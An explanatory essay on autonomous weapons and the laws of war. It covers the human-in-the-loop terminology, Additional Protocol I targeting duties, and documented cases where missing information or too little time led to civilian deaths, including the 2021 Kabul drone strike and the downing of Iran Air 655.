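# Limits on autonomous lethal decisions, and how missing knowledge and missing time kill civilians

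## What counts as a machine deciding to kill, and which rules already apply?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Newspapers call these weapons killer robots, but they need not look like robots, and some contain no artificial intelligence. Governments have argued about them for more than a decade, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference agreed in November 2026 to continue the work for another two years. The states present did not commit to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

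Diplomats are arguing over how far a machine may decide whom or what to attack. Civilians have long died when people decided on attacks with poor information or in too little time. Many of the best-documented mistakes came from attacks that people approved, with or without advice from software. For each case, it therefore matters whether the weapon was autonomous, whether software helped people choose the target, or neither.

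### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army is looking for a mobile rocket launcher that has been firing from the edge of a town. Somebody searches hours of drone video and radar returns until a long vehicle under netting turns up in a walled yard. Somebody then has to identify the vehicle, which could be a launcher or a crane truck. Verification is a separate step that is easy to skip. An analyst compares the identification with independent information, such as a newer image or a list of protected buildings, and checks that the yard still serves the purpose given in the file.

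A planner then estimates the harm to civilians from how many people live behind the wall, when the street empties, and how far the fragments of each available bomb travel. A smaller warhead or a wait until nightfall may change that estimate. A commander approves the attack or refuses it, and a crew carries it out. Somebody may still have to call it off at any point before impact, for example if a bus pulls up at the gate.

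A machine can take over part or all of every step in that sequence, though it handles some steps better than others. Software can search video for vehicles of a certain shape quickly and without tiring, and it can routinely calculate how far a blast reaches. Estimating how many people are asleep in the house next door is harder, because it depends on facts that may be in no database. Even approval can be given in advance, for any target of a certain kind that appears in a certain area during a certain period. A weapon is autonomous when a commander approves its activation in this way and its sensors and software then determine which object it hits. According to Anews, the person operating the weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

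Here, a machine "decides" when its processing determines which target the weapon attacks, whether or not it understands or intends anything. An autonomous weapon uses a target profile, the set of features that its sensors can detect and its designers treat as marking a target, such as a heat signature, an outline or a radar frequency.

In public debate, people often mistake two other kinds of system for autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted drone has no pilot on board, but its crew can make every choice about targets and force from a ground station. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets. It does not fire weapons, and people decide whether to attack. The table shows who or what carries out each step in a typical case.

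| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew and analysts | Software | Weapon's sensors |
| Identify | Crew and analysts | Software proposes, people accept or reject | Weapon compares sensor data with the target profile |
| Verify | People | People, if they check the proposal against other sources | Planners before activation; afterwards only the match with the profile |
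| Estimate civilian harm | Planners, for this strike | Planners, often with software, for this strike | Planners, for the whole area and period |
| Choose the weapon | People | Software may recommend, people choose | People, before activation |
| Approve | Commander, for this target | Commander, for this target | Commander, for the activation |
| Strike | Crew | Whichever unit receives the order | Weapon |
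| Stop if facts change | Crew | People | Supervisor, if a link exists; otherwise the weapon, if its designers provided for it |

The boundaries are less firm in practice than the columns suggest. A drone with a crew may later carry software that lets it finish an attack after the radio link fails. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular strike.

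### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Soldiers and scholars describe the human role by where it sits relative to a decision-making "loop". With a human in the loop, no attack happens unless a person starts it. For example, the crew of the American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, watches the video, picks the target and releases the missile.

With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can override it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles using criteria its operators set beforehand. Navies accept this because an incoming missile leaves too little time for anyone to approve each burst. The lack of time also makes the override a weak safeguard, at least against a mistake that becomes visible only seconds before the gun fires.

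When a human is out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack after launch. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a small propeller-driven munition that flies to an area, circles while its seeker scans for air-defence radar signals, and dives on a source that matches its target profile. That profile describes a radar signal and includes no information about people near the radar.

United States policy uses different labels for roughly the same positions. The Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so it covers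 a gun like the Phalanx. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless describes the concept as "human out of the loop". It also notes that the American categories depend on the operator's role and have little to do with how sophisticated the technology is. The directive calls weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected "semi-autonomous". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches that category to the human in the loop and the operator-supervised category to the human on the loop, and criticizes the interchangeable use of these and related terms.

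The directive does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials often speak as though American rules do. The lack of a requirement may soon matter because US targeting doctrine is changing. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV, carries an account by Bloomberg reporters who saw a revised doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and foresees others in which AI initiates them while humans monitor, which would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

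The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" don't specify how much the person knows or how long they have to decide. A supervisor counts as on the loop whether they have an outdated map and four seconds or live video and ten minutes. Theories of meaningful human control are meant to address what these terms leave out.

### Two ways for civilians to die

In law, collateral damage is civilian harm incidental to an attack on a military target, as when a bomb hits a rocket launcher as intended and also kills a family behind the wall. This is narrower than the everyday use of the term, which covers almost any civilian death in an air strike. The law tolerates some incidental harm, but the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that it may not be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects.

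Misidentification is an attack on a civilian person or object that the attacker took to be a military target. For example, a crew mistakes a civilian crane truck under netting for a military target, and the bomb hits exactly what the crew aimed at. More accurate weapons reduce collateral damage, but they don't prevent this mistake, and they make it more likely that the truck is destroyed.

The two are easy to confuse from outside. On 28 February 2026, a missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guard facility, and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, argues that this was not collateral damage, despite the school's location, because the preliminary findings point to a precision strike on the school itself, based on outdated intelligence. The weapon was a Tomahawk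 cruise missile, which people aim, so the attack was not autonomous in the sense above. US forces had reportedly used a decision-support system called Maven elsewhere in the campaign, but as of March 2026 its use in this strike was unconfirmed, and Bo thought human error was the more likely cause.

Deaths from misidentified targets and deaths from misjudged collateral damage both bear on what machines may decide, because poor information or haste can cause either. An attacker without enough information may mistake a truck-mounted crane for a launcher. Even after correctly identifying a launcher, an attacker may misjudge the collateral damage if there has been no time to count the people next door.

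### The rules of attack

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons even without a treaty about them. The main text is the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which adds to the Geneva Conventions. It defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so the rules still apply to a weapon described as defensive. The three most important duties are distinction, proportionality and precautions.

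Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which is to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. A rocket launcher meets the first condition by its nature, and a sensor can pick out its shape. A house usually meets it only by its use, which can end overnight without changing how the house looks. Similarly, civilians lose their protection under Article 51 only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a person's appearance does not settle whether they are protected.

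Article 50 of the Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 applies the same presumption to places normally used for civilian purposes, such as places of worship, dwellings and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption, so a designer who wants to program it into a machine as a numerical threshold has to choose the number.

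The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so whether a strike is lawful under this rule depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on how many civilians it killed. Article 51 separately prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. This prohibition bears on the ICRC's concern, reported by Anews, that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and therefore hard to limit.

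Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit. Where several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must stop. These duties apply even when the other side breaks the rules. A rocket crew that parks among houses to shield its launcher violates the Protocol, but the attacker must still take every precaution to protect the civilians there.

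The duty to cancel an attack is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. The treaty makes "those who plan or decide" responsible for verification, but it doesn't say who must cancel. Once a munition is out of contact, no person can learn of a change in its target in time to call off the attack. To comply with the clause, it seems that either the weapon must detect the change itself, or its users must confine it to an area so small and a period so short that no relevant change is likely.

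Long before any attack, Article 36 also requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

### States outside the treaty

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Several states that fight often or build advanced weapons had not. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. The Minab strike was therefore an attack by one non-party on the territory of another.

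Customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as legally binding, fills much of the gap because it applies whether or not a state has ratified the matching treaty. In the 1990s the ICRC (1995) set out to establish which rules of war have this status, partly because a treaty rule may not apply to a state that never joined. Henckaerts (2005), who headed the project, presents the resulting list in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*. It includes distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Some rules exist in both treaty and custom. For the protection of civilians from direct attack, the ICRC casebook cites both Article 51 of the Protocol and Rule 6 of the customary study. States agree less on the details. The United States accepts the three core duties but for years disputed that custom contains a presumption of civilian status in case of doubt,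 the rule that would most restrict a machine whose reading of a target is uncertain.

### What the attacker could have known

The law does not hold attackers to what investigators learn after a strike. When Algeria joined the Protocol, it declared that it understood "feasible" precautions as those feasible in view of the circumstances and "the information and means available at the time". Queguiner, reviewing the precautions for the ICRC's journal, likewise treats feasibility as the limit on each of them. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out the test in 2003, when it tried Stanislav Galić, a commander of the forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected.

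Attackers are judged by what they knew, but they also have a duty to verify their targets. Without that duty, an officer could avoid fault by looking at nothing. If a newer satellite image was on the server and there was time to open it, its contents count as available information, and failing to look breaches the duty. How much checking is feasible depends on the case. A patrol under fire has only seconds and its own eyes, while planners striking a fixed building from a list drawn up over months can hardly claim they lacked time. Failing to verify is not automatically a war crime, but Bo argues that a gross failure can be evidence of the intent or recklessness that such a crime requires.

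Machines change when people have to make this effort. Activating an unsupervised weapon is the last human decision, so its users must find out beforehand who is likely to pass through the area while it is active. With decision-support software, much of the effort goes into setup. Bo notes that planners can choose which datasets the software uses, and that it can flag old data and prompt a further check. She argues that choosing to let it work from outdated maps would itself violate the duty to take feasible precautions.

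## How do gaps in knowledge get civilians killed?

A knowledge gap exists when the people deciding on an attack lack a relevant fact, even if someone else knows it, or rely on information that is wrong or out of date. Every attacker has knowledge gaps, and most of these gaps do no harm. A gap gets civilians killed when correct information would have changed the target, the expected number of casualties or the decision to go ahead. The table uses the earlier example of the search for a rocket launcher at the edge of a town to show the step at which each kind of gap usually arises.

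| Gap | Step where it enters | What the attackers believe | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity | Identify | The vehicle under the netting is a launcher | It is a crane truck |
| Stale information | Verify | Rocket crews use the yard | They left in spring, and a family moved in |
| Hidden civilians | Estimate civilian harm | The house next door is empty | Nine people are asleep under its roof |
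| Contrary facts held by someone else | Approve | Nobody has reported children | An analyst in another building has seen two |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Find and identify, when software does it | The software recognises launchers reliably | Its makers never tested it in snow |

### From mistaken identity to missing messages

When soldiers mistake civilians for fighters, they have often misread an ordinary act. In May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar, Afghanistan, saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the post every day for a week. The four wore no headscarves, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four other young people, aged between 6 and 17. They had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying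 it in their headscarves, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that studies military operations for the US government.

Once people have a theory about a target, they tend to interpret new observations as support for it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, describe a task force that was looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa, Syria, in November 2016. Operators saw white bags in a walled compound and judged that they held ammonium nitrate, a bomb ingredient. They hit a truck that had left the compound, saw what looked like a second explosion, and concluded that the truck had carried explosives. On that basis, they got approval to bomb three buildings. A military review later found no ammonium nitrate, and the compound was probably a cotton gin. The review also found no second explosion. The truck had been close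 to a building, which changed how the blast looked from above.

Information that was right when recorded can also be wrong by the day of the attack. In March 2017 the US-led coalition struck four buildings in Tabqa, Syria. Commanders had chosen the targets long before but waited until allied ground forces were advancing on the town. As Hathaway and Khan recount, the file on one of two supposed headquarters relied on a single report, almost six months old, that an Islamic State security chief visited it. The intelligence on a "weapons factory" was 10 and 28 months old, and included the fact that the building had been a bakery. The coalition had about a minute of video of one headquarters and less than two minutes of the other. Its own review concluded that the strikes killed ten civilians. The preliminary findings on the Minab school point to the same kind of gap.

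Aerial cameras cannot see through roofs, trees or market awnings, so analysts have to guess who is underneath. In July 2016 American forces bombed three "staging areas" near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, expecting to kill 85 fighters. Azmat Khan investigated the strike for the New York Times in a December 2021 article, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Survivors told her that about 200 villagers had walked to four houses at the far edge of the hamlet every night for a month to get away from the fighting. She documented more than 120 civilian deaths, while the military's investigation put the number between 7 and 24. Neighbours often crowded into one house for safety, so dozens of people could be under a single roof on an empty street. In some files, however, the military took an empty street as a sign that people had fled the sound of aircraft.

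Better cameras do not protect civilians if the analysts who spot them cannot reach the people deciding whether to fire. In February 2010, a Predator drone followed three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, for about three and a half hours. Imagery analysts watching the video remotely told the drone's crew that there were children in the convoy. The analysts could not contact the American ground team directly, so the team had to rely on the crew's more threatening description and never learned about the children. Helicopters fired on the vehicles until the pilots noticed people running away in brightly coloured clothes like those Afghan women wear. CNA counts 23 civilian casualties.

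People picked the targets and aimed the weapons in all these attacks, but a weapon that selects its own target can have the same gap in knowledge. In April 2003 an American early-warning aircraft over Iraq was tracking two US Navy jets and reporting them as friendly. A Patriot air-defence battery was tracking them too, but its system did not match its track to the friendly one and classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile. An operator switched the battery to its operating mode without checking the track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later. This friendly fire killed a Navy pilot, but the same failure could destroy an airliner.

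### How often each kind of error occurs

Larry Lewis, a CNA researcher, spent years working out how often such errors happen. He and his colleagues first studied friendly fire, reconstructing each incident from investigation reports, digital records of the weapons and media accounts. CNA then applied the method to civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, adding information from outside organisations where available (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*). In Afghanistan, misidentification accounted for about half of all civilian casualties that US forces caused, although many people had assumed that most victims were bystanders near a genuine target. CNA later broadened the analysis to more than 2,000 incidents over 20 years. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* lists 12 pathways to harm, and every incident involved at least one of them.

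For a New York Times investigation of the air war against Islamic State, Khan obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian harm in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had accepted 216 of these reports as "credible", meaning that a strike more likely than not caused civilian casualties. Khan also went to the sites of 60 credible cases and found the exact impact area and surviving witnesses for 35 of them. The table compares the files with what she found at the sites. One strike can have several causes, so the rows do not add up to 100%.

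| Cause | Share of credible cases in the files | Share of casualties in the files | Share of cases at visited sites | Share of casualties at visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% | Not given | 17% | Nearly a third |
| Failure to detect civilians | A fifth | Slightly under a fifth | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |
| Secondary explosions | Not given | Nearly a third | Not given | Half |
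| Civilian entered the area after firing | More than half | 10% | Not given | Not given |

The difference probably arose because the military mostly judged its strikes from the same kind of video that had guided them. If the video did not show a family under a roof before the attack, it often did not show their bodies under the rubble either. But a pedestrian who walks into the picture seconds before impact is easy to spot afterwards. Across all 1,311 assessments, investigators made one site visit and interviewed witnesses or survivors twice in total. Lewis and a colleague had warned in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 Pentagon study that, with few troops on the ground, military reports would systematically undercount misidentifications.

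The ground sample covers only 35 sites, reporters could reach some places more easily than others, and a single strike as deadly as Tokhar can skew the share of casualties. The figures from the two wars are also hard to compare, because soldiers in Afghanistan often fired at people who seemed to threaten them at close range, while aircraft did most of the coalition's killing in Iraq and Syria. Still, both sources suggest that misidentification causes far more harm than the Pentagon's 4% implies.

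At the sites the Times visited, misidentification was as common in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones. In January 2017, a planned strike on a "foreign fighter headquarters" in East Mosul hit three civilian homes and killed 16 people, while three Islamic State buildings down the street were not hit. Drones can watch a target for hours, but they did not guarantee good information either. Common Dreams (2013) reported Lewis's finding that drone strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 were about ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. This figure does not separate the effect of the aircraft from the effects of the crews' training or missions.

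### Estimating collateral damage

US forces try to predict civilian harm through a procedure called collateral damage estimation. Before it starts, the officer who approves the strike must have "reasonable certainty" that the target performs a function for the enemy. Planners also check the no-strike list, which names protected places such as schools and hospitals. The military can remove a building from the list if it concludes that only the enemy still uses it. In early 2017, it removed a hospital in Mosul and then struck it. In the week before the strike, analysts looked at images of children at the hospital and decided that attacking at night would avoid harming them. The strike killed four civilians and injured six.

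The estimate itself has five successive levels:

1. Planners confirm the target and look for civilian or protected buildings within reach of a broad class of weapons.
2. They compare the size of the target with the area that guided or unguided weapons would affect.
3. They choose a specific weapon and measure its reach again.
4. They refine the result, for instance by changing the fuse or the angle of attack, or by taking account of the walls of nearby buildings.
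5. If civilians are still within reach, they estimate casualties from the kind of building, the usual number of occupants at that hour and the expected effect of the weapon.

Planners stop at the first level where no civilian building remains within reach, so a target can pass without anyone estimating deaths. If they do make an estimate, they compare it with the noncombatant cutoff value, the highest expected civilian toll that the approving officer may accept. Officials told the Times that they discarded targets above this value. A lawyer then reviews the strike, and a pilot can still abort it. The great majority of strikes in this campaign were arranged within minutes or hours, and for these a quick look at live video often replaced the full calculation.

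The cutoff value is an administrative limit and does not replace the proportionality rule, so a strike can fall below it and still be unlawful. The cutoff also gives planners a number to aim for. In June 2015 the Americans planned an attack by Dutch aircraft on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The Netherlands accepted only strikes expected to kill no civilians. The US Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that his staff spent hours "working and reworking" the target to make the estimate "executable". They arrived at zero deaths, with a shed as the nearest civilian concern, but displaced families were living throughout the industrial district. Using a smaller bomb lowers the estimate without reducing the amount of explosive already in the building. The explosives in the factory blew up with the bombs, and as many as 70 civilians died.

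Even a correctly calculated estimate of civilian deaths can mislead, because planners calculate it after deciding who the targets are, so it leaves out the chance that the targets are civilians. Suppose analysts identify five men in a house as fighters, and the cutoff is one expected civilian death. The bomb will kill all five men and, on average, 0.4 civilians next door. The official estimate is therefore 0.4, and the officer approves the strike. But if there is a 20% chance that all five men are civilians, the expected toll is 0.4 + (0.2 × 5) = 1.4, which is above the cutoff. A smaller bomb might cut the expected deaths next door from 0.4 to 0.1. The official estimate would fall by three-quarters, but the true expectation would fall only from 1.4 to 1.1. These numbers are illustrative, but Lewis and Ilachinski reach the same conclusion about precision weapons.

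### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, where the United States was evacuating people. American forces expected another attack and had intelligence that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. Three days later they found such a car and followed it by drone for about eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American charity.

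Observers took what Ahmadi did that day as preparation for an attack by the Afghan branch of Islamic State. According to the military investigation that Hathaway and Khan cite, the suspicious acts included "gingerly loading" a package into the car, stopping at a Taliban checkpoint, and opening and shutting a gate behind the vehicle. His colleagues later said the containers in the car held water. Stopping at a checkpoint is evidence of a plot only if attackers stop more often than other drivers, and in a city the Taliban controlled, other drivers had reason to stop too. Eight hours of video supplied many such observations, which could strengthen the observers' belief without providing much evidence about Ahmadi.

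The drone's crew fired a missile at Ahmadi late in the afternoon, as he pulled into his family's courtyard. It killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. People piloted the drone remotely, identified the target and approved the attack. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) finds two separate errors. The military mistook an aid worker for a fighter, and it did not see children who were outside the frame of the video. Because of the second error, the estimate of civilian harm would have been wrong even if the driver had been a bomber.

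American officials first said they had destroyed a vehicle full of explosives, but in September they withdrew this claim and called the strike a tragic mistake. In November, after reviewing the case, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of law, including the law of war. He also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the missile was fired, but observers missed the child at the time. According to Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, the inspector general also thought a lack of high-resolution video had played a role. Schifrin and Rogin, in *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, reported that the Pentagon promised to change its procedures but disciplined nobody.

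The strike led to reforms. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to map where civilians live and move before an attack, and to investigate mistakes and teach the lessons from them. It eventually assigned around 200 people to the work. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that about 90% of the programme was gone, according to former staff. At Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, a team of ten had shrunk to one before the war with Iran, although the command later refilled a few posts. The staff's duties would have included updating the no-strike list.

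Lewis and Ilachinski think software could have helped in Kabul. They propose decision-support programs that warn a crew when somebody new comes near the target, when a building has changed since planners made their estimate, or when a drone has started following the wrong car. They have not shown that these programs would have prevented the strike. The programs would also have to recognise people and vehicles reliably in places their makers may never have seen.

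### Recognition outside test conditions

Engineers train a recognition program by showing it thousands of labelled pictures of launchers and other vehicles, and it adjusts its calculations until it tells them apart. It may not work as well on pictures that differ from these examples. Rain, damaged sensors and unusual camera angles can cause such differences, as can an enemy who learns which features the software detects and hides them or copies them on a decoy. If the program's only categories are "launcher" and "truck", it has to label a fairground ride as one of them, and it may give that wrong label a high score.

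*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a study published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains why autonomous systems cannot always perform in the field as they did in testing. War zones are harsh, change quickly and contain people who are trying to deceive the sensors, so it is hard to collect data that represent them. The title refers to failures that are certain to occur in some form but that nobody can specify in advance. In a statement that accompanied the study, Holland Michel said that all complex weapons fail, but that the ways autonomous ones fail are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Designers can measure known errors and restrict how a weapon is used, but they learn little about unexpected conditions from testing expected ones.

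There is little public evidence from the field. The best-known case is Maven, a decision-support system that searches satellite images, video and radar. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hindered Maven, and that its accuracy can drop below 30% in desert terrain where the weather changes the landscape abruptly. The report does not explain what counted as a correct answer, and Ukraine received only a basic version of Maven in 2022. The figure suggests that a change of surroundings can make Maven less accurate, but it is not a reliable measure of the system's current accuracy.

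Armed forces could measure such errors by recording which strikes relied on the software and checking the results. The United States seems unable to do this for at least one strike. On the night of 2 February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior official said Maven had helped to find targets. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military accepted that it had killed a civilian. A spokesperson first told Airwars there was no indication of AI in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had described. Without a record of which strikes used Maven, investigators cannot tell whether it contributed to his death.

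### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time

Even a classifier that performs exactly as it did in testing can flag more civilians than fighters. Suppose a district has 1,000 men, 20 of whom are fighters, and the classifier flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the other men. It will flag 19 fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians, so only 28% of the 68 men on its list will be fighters. Most of the flagged men are civilians because civilians outnumber fighters in the district by 49 to 1.

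The share of correct flags depends on how common fighters are, how many of them the program catches, and how many civilians it flags by mistake. The table changes these factors one at a time, using illustrative numbers.

| Group of 1,000 men | Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 fighters | 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
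| 20 fighters | 1% | 19 | About 10 | About 66% |
| 500 fighters | 5% | 475 | 25 | 95% |

The group with 500 fighters resembles a test set with equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and 95% of the program's flags are right. In the district with 20 fighters, only 28% of its flags are right, although it recognises fighters just as well. An army that takes the test result as the chance that a flagged man there is a fighter will badly overestimate that chance. The risk is greatest for software that scans large populations for a small number of people, and Israel's Lavender system at one stage marked 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets.

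An army does not have to attack everyone the program flags, and checking a second source can remove many of the errors. Suppose another source, such as a reliable informant, also identifies 95% of fighters correctly and mistakes 5% of civilians for fighters, but makes its mistakes independently of the program. If the army keeps only the men whom both sources identify, about 18 fighters and two or three civilians remain, and the share of correct names rises to about 88%. This result depends on the sources being independent. An analyst who watches the same video that the program processed may misread the same bag or gesture, leaving many of the 49 civilians on the list.

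## How does lack of time to assess a target get civilians killed?

Assessment time is the time available to check a target and the civilians around it before it is too late to stop the attack. When it runs short, attackers misidentify targets and misjudge collateral damage, the same two errors that knowledge gaps cause. In these cases, someone would often have found the missing fact if they had had more time to look.

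### What checking takes time for

In the earlier rocket launcher example, an analyst who wants a second source has to find one, such as a radio intercept or an informant, and compare it with the video. An analyst who wants a new satellite image has to wait for a satellite to pass overhead. To learn who sleeps in the house next door, somebody has to watch it for at least a day. A lawyer has to read the file before advising on it. Asking another unit what it knows about the yard may take only a minute, but that unit has to answer.

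Attackers in a hurry tend to skip checks that are slow, such as the full estimate of collateral damage, or that depend on other people. An air-defence crew may decide it can't wait for headquarters to reply and rely only on its own screens. It may also misread those screens, because people under pressure attend to fewer things.

People who must answer sooner rely on less evidence and make more mistakes, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Joshua Correll and colleagues used this trade-off in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), an experiment with a simple video game. Students had to shoot men who held guns and spare men who held things like phones or wallets. With 850 milliseconds to respond, they made few errors. The researchers then cut the limit to 630 milliseconds to produce more errors, and players shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. The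 mistakes tended to match what a stereotype had led the players to expect. An experiment on students reacting to photographs can't show how often a missile crew will be wrong, but crews also have expectations, and these matter more when there is less time to look.

More time does not guarantee fewer errors, as the planned strikes against Islamic State showed. Planners may spend months working from an old file and never look for the fact that would rule out the target.

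### Imposed and chosen haste

Military forces sometimes have to hurry because an incoming threat sets the deadline. If a warship's crew waits too long to fire at a missile, the missile hits the ship. In other cases, the attacker chooses to hurry. A commander may want to hit many targets before the enemy can recover, as in the American campaign against Iran in 2026, or a headquarters may set a daily quota of targets that its staff rush to fill.

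It is harder to tell whether haste is forced or chosen when an opportunity is brief. If a wanted commander steps out of a crowded building for three minutes, his movements set the deadline. But the attacker can let him go, and so still chooses to hurry, even if missing the chance would be a serious loss.

One way to tell chosen haste from imposed haste is to ask what would happen if the attacker waited ten minutes. An attacker can remove chosen haste by deciding to wait. When haste is imposed, waiting exposes the attacker's own side to the threat, so most of the remedies have to come before the threat appears.

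Crews can only respond to the threat they believe they face. The crews that shot down Iran Air 655, two allied jets in 2003 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 all acted as if they were under attack, but none of the four aircraft was attacking them.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The airliner was on a scheduled flight to Dubai with about 290 people on board, but the ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs what happened from testimony and the ship's data tapes.

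| Time (GMT) | Aboard the Vincennes | What the recorded data show |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Radar detects an aircraft 47 nautical miles away | It is at 900 feet, just after take-off |
| 06:50 | An operator sees a code associated with Iranian F-14s, and the crew reports a fighter | The military code appears only briefly; the airliner is sending a normal civil flight code |
| 06:51 | The captain tells headquarters he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away | It is 28 miles away |
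| 06:52 | The aircraft passes 20 miles and the captain holds his fire | It is climbing through 10,000 feet |
| Shortly after 06:53:45 | An operator starts reporting that the aircraft is descending | It is still climbing |
| 06:54:05 | The captain turns the firing key | It is at about 13,000 feet and climbing |
| 06:54:43 | Two missiles reach the aircraft | It is 8 miles away, inside its assigned air corridor |

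Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire. The captain learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, but for most of that time he was preoccupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, estimated that the captain actually had less than one minute to decide. The aircraft was closing at five to six miles a minute and had not answered repeated warnings. The captain wanted to fire before it came much closer than 10 miles, partly to stay out of range of the missiles an Iranian fighter might carry.

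The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft and displayed data for people to interpret. It worked as a decision-support system and did not choose the target, and its data were accurate. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. His air-warfare adviser had the altitude on the console in front of him, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser relied on an operator who was shouting by the end. A medical team that examined the crew's testimony suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of an attack misperceive data that contradict it.

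The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it probably had not been decisive, because the crew would have treated even an unidentified aircraft as a possible enemy and had too little time to prove otherwise. Regional guidance required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist ordered a correction. Under such a default, a civilian aircraft remains a possible target if the crew runs out of time to identify it.

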